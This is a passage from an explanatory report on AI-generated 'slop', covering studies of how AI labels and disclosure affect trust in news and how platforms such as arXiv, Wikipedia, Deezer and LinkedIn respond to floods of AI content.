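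A simpler comparison between the random groups also suggests that the AI image hurt the publisher. People rated the site's quality lower after seeing the labelled AI image than after seeing the credited photograph. One participant explained, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Here again a reader assumed full automation, although the site had published the article as the work of people.

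### Doubts about authentic work

Nearly half of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated. Many were probably guessing, since the question mentioned AI and allowed only "yes" or "no". But adding the agency's credit lowered the share by only about four percentage points. A publisher that pays for real photographs may get little benefit from naming the photographer.

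Labels on AI content can also change how people see content without a label. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI images. People seem to have treated a missing label as a sign of accuracy. If they do the same with unlabelled AI images, a careless publisher could gain trust by leaving the label off.

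Doubt about authentic work also helps people who want to deny something real. A politician recorded taking a bribe can call the recording fake, and the claim becomes more believable as convincing fakes become common. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. LeeYouk adds that spectacular fake pictures of wars and disasters may lead people to underestimate real events, because genuine pictures look less dramatic.

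None of these experiments tests whether reading slop from one publisher makes people doubt an accurate article from another. Researchers could show some people a careless AI-generated article and others a sound one, then ask everyone to rate the same accurate report from a different outlet. The labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues raised trust in unlabelled false claims, so slop may not always reduce trust in other publishers.

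### Trust in news generally

If AI makes people doubt news in general, they might read less of it or rely more on the outlets they trust. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94 percent of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to identify which were AI-generated. The others saw only real pictures and named the countries where they were taken. People got 28 percent of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88 percent in the other.

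The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, from public broadcasters to TikTok. On a scale from 0 to 3, average trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.91 in the comparison group and about 0.02 points lower in the AI group.

The AI quiz had the opposite effect on behaviour. The researchers could link the quiz to visit and subscription records for about 6,000 readers. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 percent more often than the comparison group. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and by the second week the difference was no longer statistically significant. After five months, roughly 3 percent of the AI group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4 percent of the comparison group.

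Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers care how accurate a source is compared with the alternatives. In the model, AI adds less error to a trusted newspaper than to ordinary sources because the newspaper can catch some fakes. Suppose a reader thinks 5 percent of a newspaper's stories and 20 percent of those on social media are false, and the quiz raises these estimates to 6 and 30 percent. The reader now trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 15 to 24 percentage points.

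Another possible explanation is that the AI quiz was harder or more entertaining. In the comparison group, however, people who found their quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. The AI group also visited more and cancelled less than readers who hadn't taken either quiz. These results make the explanation less likely, though the researchers couldn't assign difficulty at random.

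The result applies mainly to people who already pay for a newspaper and trust it almost completely. The quiz also raised doubts about pictures elsewhere, not about the newspaper's own work. A newspaper that published AI fabrications could lose the advantage the model depends on. A follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no measurable effect on concern or trust.

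Surveys can show how much people doubt the news, but not how much of that doubt comes from AI. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 US adults, 51 percent said they generally find it difficult to tell what is true when they get news, and 42 percent said they often or extremely often come across news they think is inaccurate. People who said they came across inaccurate news more often were also more likely to find it hard to tell what is true. Neither question was about AI, and an article may seem inaccurate because of politics or ordinary mistakes.

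In a later report, Pew Research Center found that 79 percent of Americans were at least somewhat confident they would know how to check a news story, but only a quarter had the same confidence in other people, so at least some of them must be wrong about themselves or others. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that 37 percent of Americans find it difficult to know whether information about election candidates is true. Trust in federal government information on subjects from inflation to health care has also fallen since 2024, though people could have many reasons besides AI to distrust that information.

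Trust in news has been low and falling in many countries, including the UK, since 2015, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre cited by Adena and colleagues. Generative AI can't have started this decline, which began seven years before ChatGPT, but it may have made it worse. The institute's work also suggests that people mind AI more when they can see the results, as in a generated picture, than when it helps with work they don't see.

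### Disclosing or being found out

Schilke and Reimann's participants trusted people less when they disclosed AI use than when they kept quiet about it, which partly supports the claim that audiences punish honesty. But trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, which Schilke called "the worst possible outcome" in an interview with Ober.

Which choice is better for a writer's reputation depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosing costs *d* and exposure costs *e*, disclosure is the cheaper choice on average when:

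chance of exposure > *d* / *e*

Ober's three figures for the loss from disclosure average 18 percent, but there is no figure for the loss from exposure. If exposure caused a 30 percent loss, a writer would benefit from disclosing only if the chance of exposure was above 60 percent. If it caused a 90 percent loss, the chance would only need to be above 20 percent. Since most readers can't recognise AI text, a writer who doesn't care about honesty could reasonably not disclose AI use in one well-checked article.

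The more articles a writer publishes while hiding their AI origin, the greater the risk of exposure. If each of 50 articles has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the writer, the chance that at least one will is about 64 percent. Leftover chatbot text and invented sources make exposure more likely, so writers who don't check their work take the greatest risk by hiding its origin. A content farm with invented bylines has less to lose, because it can start again under another name. This is one argument for a legal duty to label AI-generated content, since reputation gives the least careful publishers little reason to be honest.

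Real scandals can't show how much of the damage to trust comes from hiding AI use. Peter Vandermeersch, whom Mediahuis suspended, had published quotations that a reporter couldn't verify. Readers would have had reason to distrust him even if he had invented the quotations without AI. A newspaper that hid its use of AI in an accurate article might lose much less trust. To separate the effects of errors and concealment, an experiment would have to vary whether the article contained errors and whether the newspaper disclosed its AI use, said nothing about it or was found out.

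The exposure results also come mainly from experiments about workplaces, and newspapers may be different. Readers rarely know a reporter as well as they know a colleague or a teacher, but they can cancel a subscription more easily than they can change jobs. The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment followed real subscriptions for months, but the newspaper hadn't hidden anything. None of the experiments follows a newspaper's subscribers after someone exposes its undisclosed AI use, so how much being found out harms a publisher remains unknown.

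## Effects on platforms and how they respond

AI has made papers, songs and posts much easier to produce, but platforms still have to decide whether to accept each one and how many people should see it. Moderators, reviewers and ranking systems handle these decisions, so they do most of the extra work, while the people who upload the material do very little.

The figures from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, give an idea of the burden. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Suppose a volunteer moderator spends five minutes on each:

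2024: 20,569 × 5 / 60 ≈ 1,714 hours

2026: 40,363 × 5 / 60 ≈ 3,364 hours

If each volunteer can give ten hours a month, arXiv now needs 165 more volunteers than it did two years earlier. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, which would take another 1,500 hours at ten minutes each.

Even a small shortage of moderators causes long delays, because unread papers pile up. If 40,000 papers arrive each month and the moderators can handle 38,000, the backlog after six months is 12,000 papers. A new paper then waits more than nine days, even though the moderators handle 95 percent of submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers, and that good ones can wait days or weeks as a result. Software can do some of the checks, such as whether references exist, but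 arXiv still relies on people to judge whether a paper is worth posting.

### What changed on the web

A large volume of AI text could also make a whole collection worse, even if no single page breaks a rule. Dolezal and colleagues tested this on new websites, using 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive dated August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with at most one per site, and used the earliest saved copy of each page. They kept only English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words. Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35 percent of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from zero before ChatGPT.

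The researchers then turned six common complaints about AI text into measurements and calculated whether each measurement rose or fell with the AI share from month to month. They also asked 853 US adults about the complaints and got about 300 answers on each.

| Complaint | People who agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | 60.9% | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
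| More false information | 75.1% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| More cheerful tone | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Fewer links to sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| More words, less content | 60.7% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| One uniform style | 83.0% | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

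A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means no such relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no real link, and the researchers counted values below 0.05 as significant. (The published answers on false information add up to 110 percent, so at least one is wrong. If the other two are right, agreement was about 65 percent, which is still a majority.)

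Only two complaints passed the test. As the AI share grew, pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another than other pages were, but the scores were only 0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means practically the same meaning, so two random pages of either kind have little in common. The difference in tone was much larger, with an average positivity score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest.

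The result on false information is weak evidence that accuracy held up. Fifty fact-checkers each examined five pages, with at most five claims per page, so they checked no more than 1,250 claims, or fewer than 40 a month. Suppose 5 percent of claims on human pages are false and 15 percent on AI pages. As the AI share grows from zero to 35 percent, the overall error rate rises from 5 to 8.5 percent. With so few claims, chance alone would typically move a month's figure by about that much, so the study could easily miss an error rate three times as high in AI text. It also counted a claim as false only if the fact-checkers found evidence against it. An invented detail that nobody can trace would be classed as "not enough evidence". The finding is therefore compatible with the audit of American newspapers, which found far more fabrications in AI-generated articles.

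The style measure is also crude, because three-letter sequences depend heavily on a page's subject and capture little of its sentence rhythm or organisation.

Correlations over time can't show that AI caused the two significant changes. Anything else that grew steadily between 2022 and 2025, such as the number of online shops among new sites, would also correlate with the AI share. Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, so 33 months give less information than 33 independent samples, and the real p-values are probably higher. The direct comparison between AI pages and other pages is better evidence, but small businesses such as roofing companies use AI a lot and have cheerful pages whoever writes them, so the type of site could explain some of the difference. Comparing the same kinds of site within a single month would be a stricter test.

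Some of the public's pessimism seems to reflect a general view of AI. Among people who took a side, 91.3 percent of those with an unfavourable view of AI agreed with the complaints, compared with 71.1 percent of the others. Dolezal and colleagues point out that platforms have systems for removing hate speech and, to some extent, false claims, but not for keeping a collection varied.

### Wikipedia's quick deletions

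On Wikipedia, volunteers normally spend about a week discussing whether to delete an article. A page that took a minute to generate could therefore occupy several editors for days. If five editors spend ten minutes each on a discussion, that takes 50 minutes in total, plus any time spent looking for sources that don't exist.

The quick-deletion rule of August 2025 removes most of this burden in the clearest cases by letting an administrator delete the page without a discussion. Leftover chatbot text and faulty citations are quick to confirm, and the page's author can see them too. An editor who used AI and checked the result carefully is unlikely to have a page deleted under the rule.

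More careful offenders can avoid the rule by deleting the chatbot's message and testing the links. Their pages then go through the ordinary discussion, where inflated claims and vague sources take longer to sort out. The rule has not stopped new material from arriving, and in July 2026, nearly a year after its adoption, the volunteers were still collecting examples such as the draft on Spanish fashion. The total number of AI-generated pages is hard to establish because editors mostly find the careless ones.

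### Deezer's unheard songs

The French music service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. On the busiest days of June 2026, they made up more than half of new uploads. Yet AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of plays, and Deezer says that up to 85 percent of those plays in 2025 may have been fraudulent.

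In streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them. Streaming services usually divide a pool of money according to plays, so each fake play that goes unnoticed takes money from other musicians. AI makes the fraud harder to spot because the fraudster can cheaply generate thousands of songs and spread the plays over them.

If AI tracks get 2 percent of plays and 85 percent of those are fake, genuine plays of AI tracks make up just 0.3 percent of all plays. That small share doesn't prove that listeners dislike the music, because Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and few people come across them. Writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that the company had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks by October 2026.

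Deezer doesn't pay royalties for plays it identifies as fake. Since July it has also deleted AI tracks that people promote with fake plays or that nobody has played for six months. These measures protect other musicians' income, but they haven't reduced uploads. Deezer identified 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, an average of about 37,000 a day, and by mid-2026 the daily figure was more than twice that. One reason may be that distributors send the same song to many services at once, so a change at one service has little effect on the uploader's profits.

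Deezer also labels AI music, and it has promised to add a switch by the end of 2026 that lets users remove AI tracks from their search results. Many listeners seem unaware that they have AI music in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 74 percent of streaming users didn't think their playlists contained any fully AI-generated music. According to Deezer's internal data, 57 percent of people do have some. The two figures may cover different groups of people, and the second depends on Deezer's own detector. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted labels on all AI music, including AI-assisted songs.

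### LinkedIn's report button

On July 30, 2026, LinkedIn began letting members report a post that "seems like AI slop". Members used the option more than a million times in less than a month, according to TechSpot's *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn*. Pangram, an AI-detection company, had flagged 41 percent of the long LinkedIn posts it examined as fully AI-generated.

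LinkedIn combines reader reports with its own detection software to reduce how many people see a post. It also tells some authors that readers thought their post looked AI-generated, and it has removed a feature that offered to improve members' posts with AI. The company says views of posts it classifies as slop fell by 40 percent within weeks.

That figure covers only the posts that LinkedIn's software recognised. If the software catches half of all slop and the other half gets as many views as before, a 40 percent fall in views of the recognised posts would reduce total views of slop by only 20 percent. LinkedIn also changed its software during this period and hasn't explained how it decides what counts as slop, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier and later figures cover the same kind of post. TechSpot adds that the fall in views doesn't show whether people are publishing less slop.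 Mike Moore, in TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button*, complained that his feed was still full of slop, though one person's feed is weak evidence.

Members' reports are poor evidence of whether AI wrote a post, since most people can hardly tell AI text from human writing. Members who report only the worst posts may do better. Reports are more useful for judging quality. If many people find a post empty, LinkedIn has a reason to show it less, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

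### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. Its moderators complain of thin papers, several papers made from one study, and dense AI-written ones. Submissions to its AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years, as Avasthi (2026) notes.

In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it introduced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to nonexistent papers or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm each decision and that authors can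 appeal.

Research integrity experts welcomed the suspension but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The suspension also applies to few papers. One in 277 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, and at that rate about 146 of arXiv's September submissions would have had one. The real number may well be higher because arXiv's papers haven't been peer reviewed, but most thin papers probably have genuine references.

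On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. The rule is easy to apply because moderators don't have to determine how anyone wrote a paper. But telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, points out that co-authors can avoid the limit by taking turns submitting, since it applies to the submitter.

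Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September. A single month can't show that the limit failed, since submissions might have risen further without it. Even a widely followed limit might have only a small effect on the total. If 1,000 people had each sent five papers in September, the limit would have cut their papers from 5,000 to 2,000, a reduction equal to about 7 percent of that month's submissions. At the past two years' average growth of nearly 3 percent a month, the total would return to its earlier level within three months.

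If the aim is to share moderators' time fairly, the time a sound paper from an occasional author has to wait would be a better measure of success than the total.

Avasthi, a scientist, objects that the number of volunteers now determines how much science arXiv can publish. Someone who uses AI agents and laboratory automation may have more than two good results in a month, and rejected papers also count towards the limit. She disclosed that Claude had organised her complaints into a draft, which she then argued with and revised. Her objection is strongest for small teams, which have few co-authors to share the submissions. But unless arXiv checks papers less carefully, it can't post them faster than its moderators can check them. Without a limit, authors with many papers would still have to wait, and so would everyone else.

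In November 2025, SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026). The pause excluded careful work on AI but did not stop people from submitting AI-written papers on other subjects.

### Search engines and AI answers

Search engines decide which AI-generated pages people find. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for sites whose informational text is mostly machine-written. They judged each site from 15 pages, because a detector's mistakes on single pages matter less when it scores many. In tests, using 15 pages instead of one cut the share of AI sites missed from about 15 percent to 1.5 percent. With 15 pages, the method wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of human sites. Platforms could use the same approach on accounts, since they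 can see everything an account has posted.

Researchers sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written, and for about two thirds of the questions, at least one such site appeared in the first 20 results. The true figures are probably higher, because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

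AI search tools read pages for the user and cite some of them. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran a detector on the pages the tools cited. The detector classed about 16 percent of the distinct sources as AI-generated, according to the summary in *User First Intelligence* (2026).

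These tools may even favour such pages. In a study that *User First Intelligence* also covers, Kakimov and colleagues examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. On subjects that affect people's health or money, the Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for each document's ranking. AI-written pages often answer a question directly and in general terms, which may make them easy to quote.

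Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found more reassuring results in 55,393 popular searches from March and April 2026. The domains that AI Overviews cited were more credible than those in the ordinary results beside them, although nearly 30 percent of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page. Credible domains can still carry AI-generated text, since established newspapers also publish it, and an AI-generated page can be accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos suggest that developers might leave out AI-generated sources, particularly if these turn out to be of lower quality.

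The greater risk is that copies of an error seem to confirm it. If a chatbot invents a figure and a website publishes it, an AI search tool may repeat the figure with a link to that website. If a second writer then copies the answer, the figure appears to have another source.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Example | What the platform needs | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or deletion | Wikipedia's quick deletions, arXiv's suspensions | Proof about a particular item | Remove the obvious faults |
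| Limit on volume | arXiv's two papers a month | A reliable identity for each submitter | Use co-authors or extra accounts |
| Loss of income | Deezer's refusal to pay for fake plays | Evidence of fraud | Make fake plays look real |
| Lower ranking | LinkedIn's reduced reach | A score for each post | Change the style, post more |
| Label | Deezer's tags | A detector or an honest declaration | Rewrite, or don't declare |
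| User filter | Deezer's planned switch | The same as for a label | The same as for a label |

A platform needs stronger evidence for measures that do more harm when applied wrongly. A wrongful ban can keep a researcher off arXiv for a year, while a wrong score on LinkedIn means fewer people see a post. If half of Deezer's uploads are human-made, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of those would mislabel about 90 tracks a day. Deleting them immediately would be hard to defend, but hiding them only from listeners who had chosen to avoid AI music would do less damage. But authors may never find out that a platform has ranked their work lower, in which case they can't appeal.

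The measures also help different people. Labels and filters help audiences, but moderators still have to process every upload, and a label may reduce trust in good work. Limiting uploads reduces moderators' work and needs no detector, but it treats a productive researcher the same as a spammer. Taking away income deters only people who upload for the platform's money, not a consultant who posts on LinkedIn to attract clients or a researcher who wants a longer list of publications.

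### The case for slop

Kommers and colleagues think these measures, which all treat slop as a nuisance, overlook why people make and watch it. They argue that people collectively want more content than humans can supply, especially on subjects with a tiny audience. Suppose the 40 members of a village choir would each pay $2 for a song about their conductor. That raises $80, but a songwriter charges $300, so nobody writes the song. An AI tool that costs $1 can make one. It may be mediocre, but the choir would otherwise have no song. Kommers and colleagues give the examples of a video of a relative dancing and a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger.

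They also argue that critics have a poor record of judging popular culture. In 1939 the art critic Clement Greenberg condemned kitsch, including Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures, as mechanical and formulaic. Americans now call many of those songs classics, and Rockwell has his own museum. The researchers say that even if slop is inferior, people can use it to express something that matters to them.

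The argument about demand is convincing for the choir's song, but the choir requested it. The song might therefore not be slop under Willison's definition, which covers only content that people neither requested nor reviewed. Demand for unrequested material is harder to establish. A video about a jilted cartoon cat can attract 186.5 million views, but those views may only show that a platform put the video in front of people. On Deezer, software made up much of the apparent audience for AI music.

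Slop may take little effort to make or view, but other people also have to deal with it. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that employees can use it to produce pointless documents, scientists to produce a stream of minor papers, and dictators to produce propaganda. In the first two cases, a colleague or a moderator has to read the result, and an account of slop's benefits should subtract the time this takes.

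The comparison with kitsch is also incomplete, because people remember the songs and pictures that lasted and have forgotten most of what was published alongside them. Greenberg's mistake about Rockwell shows that a critic can wrongly dismiss a whole category, but not that a typical item in it is valuable.

The cultural argument is also stronger for some kinds of slop than for others. Li and Banks describe work by Stanusch and colleagues, who sorted AI videos on TikTok and Instagram into types. One type shows people in authority as toddlers, which is recognisable satire and can express a shared opinion. Another imitates amateur footage of natural disasters. Viewers who know that such a video is fake may still enjoy it, but those who are fooled wrongly believe that a disaster happened.
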